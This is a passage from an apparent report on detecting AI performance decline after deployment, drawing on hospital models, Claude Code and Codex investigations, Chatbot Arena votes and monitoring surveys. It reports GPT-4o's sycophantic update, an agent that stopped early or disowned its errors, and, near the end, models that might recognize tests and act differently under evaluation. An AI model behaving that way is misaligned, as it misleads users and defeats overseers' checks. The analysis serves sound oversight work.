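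Successful treatment does not seem to explain much of the change in the veterans' score. If it did, hospitalizations and deaths should have fallen mainly among the flagged veterans. Between 2016 and 2020, they fell among flagged veterans by 22% relative to the whole population, and among the rest by 21%.

### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes directly from owners in 2018, planning to renovate and resell them within months. It used algorithms to forecast prices, and it could lose money on any home whose future price it overestimated.

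On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced in its third-quarter results that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected, and that its forecasts had been too low at some times and too high at others. American house prices had risen very quickly in the first half of 2021, and the rise then slowed. The company's account therefore describes a volatile market that its forecasts could not follow, and gives no sign of a slow decline in the model.

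Zillow was also expanding fast. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter, up from 3,805 in the second, but sold only 3,032. It could not check a price forecast until the home sold, and it was buying about three homes for every one it sold. On 18 October it stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, blaming a backlog of renovations and limited capacity. Two weeks later it gave price forecasting as the main reason for closing its home-buying business.

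In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group*, filed in federal court in Seattle, shareholders allege that Zillow was behind on its targets and ran an internal campaign, Project Ketchup, to buy more homes. They also allege that Zillow raised offers above the prices its algorithms produced and limited its human pricing specialists' power to correct those prices.

These are allegations. In December 2022 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue, but at that stage a judge must assume the alleged facts are true. In 2024 he allowed the shareholders to sue as a group, but that ruling also did not establish what had happened inside the company.

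If the allegations about Zillow are true, only some of them describe too much trust in an algorithm. Stopping specialists from correcting the algorithm's prices would be an example, but raising offers above those prices would mean that managers overrode it because they wanted more homes. Zillow is therefore a poor example of gradual degradation, though it shows how much an organization can commit to a model's predictions before learning whether they were right.

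### Undetected decline and overconfidence

| Case | What changed | Who noticed, and how | What users did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer model | Missed deaths rose from 41.0% to 57.5%, for at least seven months | Researchers, from past records | Received fewer prompts; their trust is unknown |
| Sepsis model | Alerts rose 43% within weeks; accuracy unknown | Nurses, from their workload | Complained, and the hospital paused the alerts |
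| Veterans' score | Precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between 2016 and 2020 | Researchers, from past records | Kept using the score to track palliative care |
| Mayo Clinic's model | Troponin results went missing; accuracy unknown | Data scientists, from input statistics | Received status messages; their response is unknown |
| Zillow | Price forecasts failed within a few months | The company, from expected resale prices | Bought much faster, then stopped |

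Most of these studies measured the model's performance but not users' trust in it. They are good evidence that a model can get worse for months or years without anyone correcting it, but much weaker evidence that its users were overconfident. Showing overconfidence would require knowing what users believed about the model's reliability, or at least how often they acted on its output, during the decline.

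In the cancer centre, for example, some clinicians may have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that a patient was not close to death. They would have been relying on the model more than its accuracy justified. Others may have treated prompts as occasional reminders and used their own judgment for all other patients. The missing prompts would then have done less harm, even though the model's error rate was the same.

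The sepsis case has the clearest evidence of how users reacted, but no measure of whether the model had got worse. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* comes closer to covering both. It compares the live performance of a model that predicts death after surgery with the model's original test results and, for a subset of cases, records what clinicians did in response to its scores. The AUC was modestly lower in live use, but the patients also differed from those in the original data, so the drop may not reflect decline over time.

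The Veterans Health Administration could have measured doctors' trust in the model with one yearly survey question asking how many of 100 flagged patients they expected to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. The correct answer fell from about 18 at the start to 14 at the end. Few doctors could have noticed this decline from their own experience, because a doctor with 50 flagged patients would have seen about seven of them hospitalized or die instead of nine.

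## Language model services: company reports and user complaints

Commercial language models, unlike the hospital models, draw frequent public complaints from users but have few performance records. Outsiders can seldom measure how often a service is right.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, used a language model to sort 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. The most common complaints were about whether the chatbots worked correctly. But the researchers did not check the complaints against the chatbots' performance. They also collected top-ranked posts, so their counts partly reflect which complaints other readers liked.

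Anthropic and OpenAI have investigated several waves of user complaints and published their findings. Each company chose what to disclose, but their reports are the best available evidence on whether users or suppliers notice a decline first.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is a program that lets Anthropic's Claude models read and edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes it had made.

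On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort" from high to medium. This setting controls how much text the model generates to work through a problem before it acts. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the program and later made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the new default. After more complaints, the company reversed the change on 7 April.

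On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, to make them cheaper and faster to resume. The deletion was meant to happen once, but a bug repeated it at every later turn. The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier edits, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

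On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. The company therefore instructed the model to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more. The instruction made the model worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

Each change was abrupt, but together they looked like a vague decline because they affected different people at different times. A developer who had already set the effort to high would not have noticed the new default, and one who never left a session idle would not have encountered the bug. Willison had 11 Claude Code sessions open when he read the report, and he often leaves sessions idle for an hour or more. From 26 March to 7 April, some users had both the lower effort and the bug. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three changes was active.

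As with the insurer's broken data feed, a severe fault can look mild on average. If a bug cuts the success rate from 90% to 45% in one session out of ten, the average falls only to 85.5%, while a few users find the product almost useless.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from normal variation in feedback. Its own staff did not reproduce the problems. Many staff used a version built for testing new features, and even when they tested the public version, an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the deletion bug in most sessions. The bug had also passed human and automated code review and several kinds of software test. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause after they started looking for it.

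The length instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the model's instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not name the evaluation or say whether 3% meant percentage points. The drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation, although at least one score will drop by chance if a company runs enough evaluations.

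A drop of this size is easy to miss without a statistical comparison designed for small changes. On a 500-task test with an 80% success rate, the scores of two runs typically differ by up to about 2.5 points by chance alone.

Outside measurements do not establish how much worse Claude Code became. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, quotes Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in code quality. That figure combines defects, security problems and task completion, but Nolan does not explain how. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks and the older Opus 4.1 in 51%. Those tests compare two models, so they cannot show whether Claude Code declined in March.

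Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changed Claude Code's instructions. It also promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less intelligent. Wider use of the public version might not have exposed the deletion bug, since testers of that version had missed it. Gradual releases are more promising because they let the company compare users with and without the change during the same week.

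### One team's 6,852 sessions

In early April, before Anthropic published its report, Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint on the software site GitHub. She wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering and that her team had seen a decline since February, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* quotes her saying that every senior engineer on the team had similar experiences.

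*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 6,852 session logs from four software projects, covering 30 January to 1 April. benvanik, who posted the text, said that Claude had produced it from his data. Its main measure, the number of files the agent read for each edit, was 6.6 up to 12 February, 2.8 from then until 7 March, and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits made to files the agent had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

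Reading the surrounding code before changing it is good practice, but the number of files read doesn't measure whether the edits were correct. The ratio of reads to edits also falls when an agent edits more, even if it reads just as much. Reads fell from 46.5% of the agent's actions to 31.0%, while edits rose from 7.1% to 15.4%. If the share of edits had not changed, the ratio would have fallen only to 4.4. The additional edits could be repairs to earlier mistakes or useful work. The team could have distinguished between them by counting how many edits passed the projects' tests and how many it later had to undo.

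The team also changed how it worked during this period. In February, it ran one to three sessions at a time. In early March, it moved to between five and more than ten, across ten projects. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, while the number of messages people typed stayed at about 5,700 a month. Agents with new projects and less supervision might behave differently even if the model were the same. The February baseline is also small. The published percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the good period and 14,900 in the worst one.

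A script that blocked the agent from stopping early or disowning errors was triggered 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March, and never before. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because benvanik's team wrote the script in response to this behaviour. Unless they also ran it on the older logs, the earlier zero may only mean that the script did not yet exist.

The timing also complicates the case against Anthropic's three changes, because the ratio had already fallen from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before Anthropic lowered the default effort. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (posting as bcherny) gave another possible cause. When Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to reason. The "good" period therefore includes the switch to a new model, and the change seen in the logs may partly reflect differences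 in how the two models behave.

Cherny rejected one of the report's main claims, which linked the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. He replied that the change affected only the display, and that Claude might have misread the logs because they no longer contained the hidden text. The report's own estimates support him on timing, since they show that the length of the reasoning had fallen by about two-thirds before Anthropic began to hide it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms Laurenzo reported fit the causes Anthropic found, though Anthropic's report does not confirm all her claims.

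Unusually, the logs also contain evidence of reliance. Encouraged by February's results, benvanik expanded his use of the agents in early March, when the ratio had already fallen by more than half. If that fall reflected worse work, the team kept increasing its reliance for about three weeks after the decline began. But the agents may still have been working well in February, when the team merged 191,000 lines of code and counted this as a success. After 8 March, benvanik went back to supervising single sessions. User interruptions rose from 0.9 per 1,000 actions in the good period to 5.9 in mid-March and 11.4 by the end of the month.

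Cherny later examined five transcripts from another dissatisfied user and described his findings in a reply on Hacker News. The effort setting had been high throughout. The model had generated no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Five transcripts are too few to show how common this was, but they gave engineers a specific cause to investigate that was not among the three in Anthropic's April report.

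### Earlier investigations at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had faced a similar wave of complaints in 2025. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, the company blamed three bugs in the systems that run its models. From 5 August, one of them sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Two other bugs, introduced in late August, sometimes made models choose unsuitable words or put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers.

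Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. The problem was hard to identify partly because a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. A small number of people had repeated problems while most had none, so users' accounts contradicted each other. The company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from single mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

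Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on the systems that serve customers. The problems of 2026, however, came from Claude Code's settings and software. They did not affect the API, which gives other programs direct access to the models, so even continuous tests through the API would have missed them.

A supplier's announcement that it has fixed a problem may not apply to every customer. Anthropic marked the 2025 problems as resolved in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September. It was then still rolling out the server fix on Amazon's Bedrock service, where the bug had affected far fewer requests.

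In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that automated evaluations had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

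OpenAI thinks one cause was its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. An organization that judged its AI assistant by staff satisfaction could have recorded this update as an improvement.

OpenAI's investigation of its coding agent, Codex, was less conclusive. Complaints had grown around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025, although neither staff experience nor the main product statistics showed a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team moved all OpenAI employees to the public setup, linked user reports to the exact hardware involved, and spent a week testing possible causes. The team found no single large fault that explained a steady decline.

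They did find several smaller problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so they removed it. A bug that made answers switch language in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More users were also having long conversations in which Codex repeatedly replaced the earlier text with a summary, and its performance fell with each summary. People could therefore have been getting worse results from the same model.

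Users also complained that tasks took longer, although OpenAI's figures showed that response times had improved. Both may have been true, because in some sessions the model kept retrying a task with longer and longer time limits, so the whole task could take longer even when each response was quick.

The investigation missed at least one serious fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch explains that Codex began removing certain settings from the programs it ran on 1 October 2025. On some computers, those programs could no longer find the fast mathematics software or graphics chips they needed, and switched to slower methods without warning. In his test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71. He reported the cause in January 2026, and OpenAI fixed it the next day, 100 days after the first affected release. The fault did not affect most users, so it would barely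 have changed an average across all of them.

In most of these published cases, users noticed a problem before the supplier understood it. But the cases are a biased sample, because suppliers have little reason to report faults that their tests caught before release, and nobody can report a decline that went unnoticed. The cases show that a supplier's tests can miss problems that users see, but not how often this happens.

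### Harsher votes on unchanged models

People may also complain because they expect more than they used to. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, so voters cannot mark a model down for its reputation.

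The researchers analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions. Some models were dated versions that suppliers had published as unchanging, and others had files that anyone could download. They excluded product names that a supplier could attach to a newer model. The votes covered 106 models in 2,231 pairs.

For each pair, they estimated how the chance of a "both are bad" vote changed over time:

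chance of "both are bad" = starting level for that pair + β × months since May 2023.

Each pair has its own starting level, so weak models are not mistaken for strict voters. The average monthly change in votes on the same two models, β, was 1.71 percentage points, which is large given that the average share of such votes was 17.1%. Among the 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, the share rose in every pair and went from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

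In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed at about two-thirds. If voters had simply become careless, that share should have moved towards 50%.

The ranking was less steady in 2023, when the stronger model's share at one point fell 9.4 points below its May level. Those months had few votes and a small set of early models, so the drop may not mean much, but the evidence for a stable ranking is good only from about December 2023.

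Meanwhile, the models on the site improved greatly. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet visitors voted "both are bad" about as often at the end (20.6% of all votes on the site) as at the start (19.4%).

A change in who was voting does not seem to explain the result. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month and found that the same identifier's share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. For the 1,292 identifiers that judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though this estimate is much less precise. The chance that a new voter's first recorded vote was "both are bad" also rose, by 1.25 points for each month later that the voter arrived. An organization would therefore not avoid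 the problem by keeping the same reviewers or by replacing them.

The site derives its identifiers from network addresses, so one identifier can cover everyone in an office, and one person can have several. Some of the apparent change in a single voter may come from different people using the same connection. The site's visitors are also unusually interested in AI and may hear about better models sooner than most employees.

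The rise might instead have come from visitors asking harder questions. The researchers did not have the text of the requests, but they knew each request's language, length and seven difficulty labels. Adjusting for these lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. For easy requests in English with a single answer, the rise was 1.30 points. However, these measures together explained only about 2% of the variation in votes, so they could have missed a gradual shift to harder requests.

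The exact size of the rise is also uncertain. Most of the votes (92%) came in 2024, and many pairs appeared for only a couple of months, so the 15-month trend comes from joining many short, overlapping records. Among the few pairs with votes over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month. The data end in August 2024, and nobody has shown whether standards kept rising at the same rate over the next two years.

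The votes also don't show whether voters began to demand better answers or learned to spot mistakes that were there from the start. The difference matters for calibrated trust, because a manager who now expects a more elegant report may think worse of a system that is as accurate as ever. But if managers have learned to recognize invented references, their opinion of the system is more accurate than before, and they ought to trust it less.

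### Using a frozen reference

The drift was similar for most models, so Chen and colleagues could correct for it with a frozen reference, something unchanged that people judge alongside the product. They examined 18 fixed models with at least 10,000 votes each. "Both are bad" votes rose clearly over time for 17 of them, so a supplier looking at each model alone would have concluded that nearly all had got worse.

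For each model, the researchers then estimated the monthly drift using only pairs that excluded that model, and subtracted the estimate from the model's results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction was not perfect for every model, as three still showed a clear rise and one showed a clear fall.

Suppose the insurer from earlier sections uses an AI assistant to draft letters. In January, staff reject 12% of its drafts, and in June they reject 20%. The insurer has also kept an older model on its own computers and mixes that model's drafts in without labels. Staff reject 15% of those in January and 21% in June. The change that is specific to the assistant is

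(20 − 12) − (21 − 15) = 2 points.

The other six points come from something that affected both models. Staff may have become stricter, or the letters may have become harder to write, in which case subtracting the six points would hide a real fall in reliability. To measure the staff's standards separately, the insurer could save some of the older model's January drafts with the original requests and have staff judge the drafts again in June.

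| Drafts that staff judge | Rejected in January | Rejected in June | What could explain the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model's January drafts, judged twice | 15% | 19% | Stricter staff |
| Older model's new drafts | 15% | 21% | Stricter staff or harder letters |
| Current assistant's new drafts | 12% | 20% | Stricter staff, harder letters or a worse assistant |

In this example, stricter standards account for four points, harder letters for two, and the assistant for two. The calculation is correct only if the effects add up, staff do not remember the old drafts, and harder letters affect both models equally. The last condition may not hold, because a newer assistant might handle harder letters better.

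Chen and colleagues recommend saved requests and answers as a stricter reference than a frozen model alone. They also advise publishing the uncorrected figure next to the corrected one, because users' needs may really have grown. The insurer's customers, for example, might reasonably expect clearer letters than they did a year ago, and an unchanged assistant would then no longer do the job well enough.

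### What a complaint is evidence of

A complaint is good evidence that a user got less than they expected, but weaker evidence that the product changed. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a user wrote that the model had been extraordinarily impressive in its first days but no longer was. Either a fault or the novelty wearing off could produce this impression. Someone replied that OpenAI had recently released a fix, but did not say what it fixed.

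Timing helps to separate the two. At the rate measured on Chatbot Arena, rising standards would have added less than three points to the rejection rate between 4 March 2026, when Anthropic lowered the effort setting, and its report 50 days later. The Chatbot Arena rate is old and comes from a different group of users. Still, slowly rising standards are a poor explanation for a sharp increase in complaints within a few weeks, and a better one for dissatisfaction that builds over a year.

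Complaints about specific symptoms, such as Thai characters in English answers, are more informative than general disappointment because users' rising expectations can't explain them. A report that the model "feels dumber" could have many causes, and its value depends on the evidence the user can include. In both of Anthropic's investigations and in OpenAI's work on Codex, engineers made progress when users sent examples that they could trace or reproduce.

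As an invented example, suppose a service has a 10% chance of a real decline in a given month. Complaints surge after 80% of real declines, but also in 20% of other months, perhaps after a popular post. After a surge, the chance of a real decline is 31%. If complaints that include a reproducible fault appear in 40% of months with a decline and 2% of other months, the chance of a decline after such complaints is 69%. The example illustrates why an organization should investigate a surge without assuming that it knows the cause.

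As with the cancer model's missing prompts, an absence of complaints is not always reassuring. The GPT-4o trial shows that users may like an answer that is bad for them. The organizations that rely on a model most heavily may also complain least, because they may not notice a drop in quality when software passes the AI's output straight to the next step. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that the drop may then stay hidden until several tasks later.

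Suppliers' reassurances need checking too. Nolan reports that Anthropic's early messages implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and that some users felt the company had made them doubt their own judgment. Anthropic disputes that it lacked transparency. A software consultant quoted by LeadDev noted that the full explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. Even then, one user told the company that he did not believe it had fixed everything. His distrust may have outlasted the faults, as participants' distrust did in the betting experiment, or he may have encountered another fault. According to InfoQ, a different user found the length instruction still in place after Anthropic had announced its removal.

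Status pages do not always show whether a service is giving wrong answers or slow ones. When OpenAI opened the incident *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on 27 October, it listed three affected services but did not say whether their responses were late, missing or incorrect.

An organization can check for a decline itself by rerunning saved tasks with known answers through the same product and settings that its staff use. If the product repeatedly fails tasks it used to pass, stricter judging does not explain the failures. If it still passes them, the organization has ruled out a large decline on those tasks but not on new kinds of work. Without a record of the model version, effort setting and software release behind the original results, the organization could establish that the product had changed but might not be able to tell whether the supplier had altered the model or a colleague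 had altered the settings.

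## Surveys and reviews of how organizations monitor AI

Few organizations publish records of how they check their AI systems, so most of the evidence comes from people describing their own workplaces. This evidence suggests that many organizations test a system around the time they adopt it and later assume it still works.

### What practitioners worry about

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after deployment. Experts from more than ten federal agencies took part, along with about 200 from universities and industry. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attendees' remarks and excerpts from 87 papers into six kinds of monitoring: whether a system still works as intended, whether the service runs consistently, how people interact with it, whether it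 is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society.

Attendees had trouble with the basic steps of detecting a decline. They lacked good ground truth for comparing outputs, and they asked how to tell when a model had become stale. One asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. Others wanted agreed thresholds at which a drop in performance would trigger a review.

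Another attendee said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". If an analyst at the insurer finds that routing accuracy has fallen to 91%, the finding will have no effect unless somebody has the authority to suspend the system or send more claims to adjusters.

Attendees repeatedly raised cost and incentives. They said that suppliers have little reason to build monitoring tools unless customers will pay for them, and that companies have little reason to report incidents. Human reviewers are expensive, and so is following an AI agent through a long task. Several remarks were about missing standards, including the lack of agreement on what to measure. One attendee warned that an organization with too few AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence".

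Attendees also named two ways a well-funded monitoring programme can go wrong. In the streetlight effect, people measure what is easy to measure, such as response time, and neglect correctness. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being informative once people are pressured to improve it. For instance, if the insurer rewarded adjusters for rarely overruling the system, the override rate would fall regardless of the system's accuracy.

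An attendee expected people to ignore pop-up feedback surveys unless they were unhappy, which would make the results look worse than the typical user's experience. Employees may also use AI through personal accounts, where their employer cannot see the output.

Discussion of how people interact with AI made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the papers. One attendee asked how to document changes in users' behaviour after they work with a system. Rao and colleagues think the difference between the workshops and the papers could mean that researchers have neglected the monitoring of these interactions.

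The remarks show what practitioners worry about, but not how common each problem is. The organizers asked specifically for gaps, barriers and open questions, so attendees had little reason to describe monitoring that worked. Ten complaints about cost might come from ten organizations that do no monitoring, or from ten that do a lot and find it expensive.

### How many hospitals check their models

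Some of the best figures come from American hospitals, because the American Hospital Association surveys them nationally. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analysed 2,174 hospitals' answers from 2024. Of these hospitals, 1,752 used predictive models, such as models that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis.

| What the hospital did for most or all of its predictive models | Share of hospitals that used such models |
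|---|---|
| Tested accuracy on its own patients' data | 65.6% |
| Tested for bias on its own patients' data | 52.9% |
| Monitored the models after deployment | 53.3% |
| All three | 46.7% |
| None of the three | 32.6% |

The first and third rows differ by 12 percentage points, so at least 12% of these hospitals had tested most of their models for accuracy but did not monitor most of them afterwards. Such a hospital had good reason to trust its models at first but might not find out if they later got worse.

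Hospitals that monitored most of their predictive models were about as likely to have connected a language model to their patient records (40.4%) as hospitals that did not (39.4%). As a result, about 46% of the hospitals that used both kinds of AI were not monitoring most of their predictive models. Hospitals that did monitor were much more likely to be planning to add a language model within a year, so some of them may have been moving more cautiously.

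An earlier analysis led by Paige Nong used the same survey's 2023 data and found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. The 2024 figures are higher, but the two analyses may differ in how they counted hospitals that tested only some of their models. The exact share of hospitals that monitor their models is also uncertain. A review of hospital AI, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, cites 58.1% for 2024.

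In the 2023 data, hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them. Nong said that hospitals with less money buy models "off the shelf", and these may not suit their patients. MedTech Dive reported that about 79% of hospitals with predictive models got some from the company that supplied their record system. Each side can then easily assume that the other is monitoring the models. The supplier often can't see patient outcomes, and the hospital may not know how the model works or when the supplier changes it.

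The 2024 survey was returned by 51.5% of hospitals. Everson and colleagues adjusted for differences in size, ownership and location, but could not adjust for how diligent the hospitals were. If only 40% of the hospitals that didn't respond monitored their models, the true national share would be about 47%.

One person answered for each hospital, and "monitored" could describe very different work. Mayo Clinic's data scientists checked their palliative care model's inputs twice a week, while another hospital might look at a supplier's summary once a year, and both could truthfully say they monitored their AI. The published figures also don't show what a hospital does when monitoring reveals a decline.

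### How often employees check AI output

Surveys of individual workers suggest that a lot of AI output goes unchecked. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. That group could include both employees who did this once on a minor task and employees who do it daily with contracts, so the figure doesn't measure how often workers check AI output.

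In a July 2024 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 27% of respondents whose organizations used generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its output before using it. A similar share said that employees checked no more than a fifth of it. Respondents were estimating what happened across a whole organization, which few of them could have observed directly.

In January 2026, Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, published a survey of more than 1,100 software developers. In the survey, 96% said they did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project.

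Sonar benefits if companies worry about unchecked code. The two figures contradict each other less than they seem to, because a developer can doubt that code is always correct and still sensibly skip checking a script that will run once. The survey is good evidence that distrust does not reliably lead to checking, as Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance would suggest. It can't show that developers checked too little without the error rate of the unchecked code.

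The surveys from 2024 and 2025 also describe people using much weaker AI models than today's. Under Lijo's model of checking time, people should check less if errors have become rarer since then. An employer would need recent figures for both errors and checking on the same work to find out whether employees now check too little.

### When people misjudge their own experience

Self-reports can be badly wrong even when people have no obvious reason to mislead. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showed this in a 2025 trial with 16 experienced software developers. They worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they used AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

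Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. After finishing, they thought it had shortened them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

After months of experience, their average estimate had moved by only four points, although their first guess was off by 43 points. Outside experts did no better: economists had forecast a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

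The developers never did the same task both with and without AI, so they had no direct comparison. Staff in an office where everyone has an AI assistant also lack this comparison. They can describe how the work feels, but they don't see how long it would have taken without the assistant.

METR's trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from about 2% to 39%. It measured the developers' speed, not how well they judged the AI's individual answers. They may have judged those well, since they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. METR also did not test whether people exaggerate how often they check the AI's work. The trial does show that skilled users can sincerely report an effect in the wrong direction, so an organization should be wary of relying only on a staff survey to show that a system still helps.

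METR began a larger study in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026. AI now appeared to cut task time by 18% for ten developers from the first trial (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for 47 newly recruited developers (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR thought the real savings were probably larger.

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the study, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. The study therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR called the new data unreliable and decided to redesign the experiment.

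The 2025 slowdown is therefore out of date as an estimate of how AI affects developers. The follow-up also shows that an organization can wait too long to measure. Once staff depend on a system, few will volunteer to work without it, so the organization can no longer make the comparison that could show whether their dependence is justified.

### An outside check on Anthropic's monitoring

An organization can also be overconfident in its monitoring. Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it has let METR examine parts of that argument. One part concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

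*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, describes how Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training.

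They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reassuring result is weak evidence if monitoring would probably have produced it even when a serious problem existed. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of a serious problem, and monitoring finds nothing in 90% of cases without a problem and in 60% of cases with one. A clean result then lowers the chance of a problem only to about 7%. If monitoring missed just 5% of serious problems, a clean result would lower it to 0.6%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion and still doubt its methods.

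Confidence based on a model's limited abilities also becomes outdated as models improve. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also agreed that the risk was low, again partly because the models had limited abilities. In the report under review, Anthropic argued that its assessment would extend to future models within certain limits. Such an argument needs to be checked again whenever a model becomes more capable.

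Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges some of these weaknesses. Its stated limitations include the possibility that the company underestimates its models' hidden abilities and how often the models recognize tests. A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test could pass every evaluation and still cause trouble in use.

Jurkovic and colleagues call METR's review "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they did not test the monitoring systems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

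METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. That section covers AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests in this area had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the top for the tests to measure further progress.

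These reviews concern rare and extreme harm, not a claims system that slowly makes more mistakes. The same commentary describes a more ordinary failure. Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months. During that time, its assessment of chemical and biological risk relied on a safeguard that was not fully working. The company then revised that assessment for the worse. Regularly testing the classifiers with requests they should block might have exposed the gap sooner.

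### What the rules require

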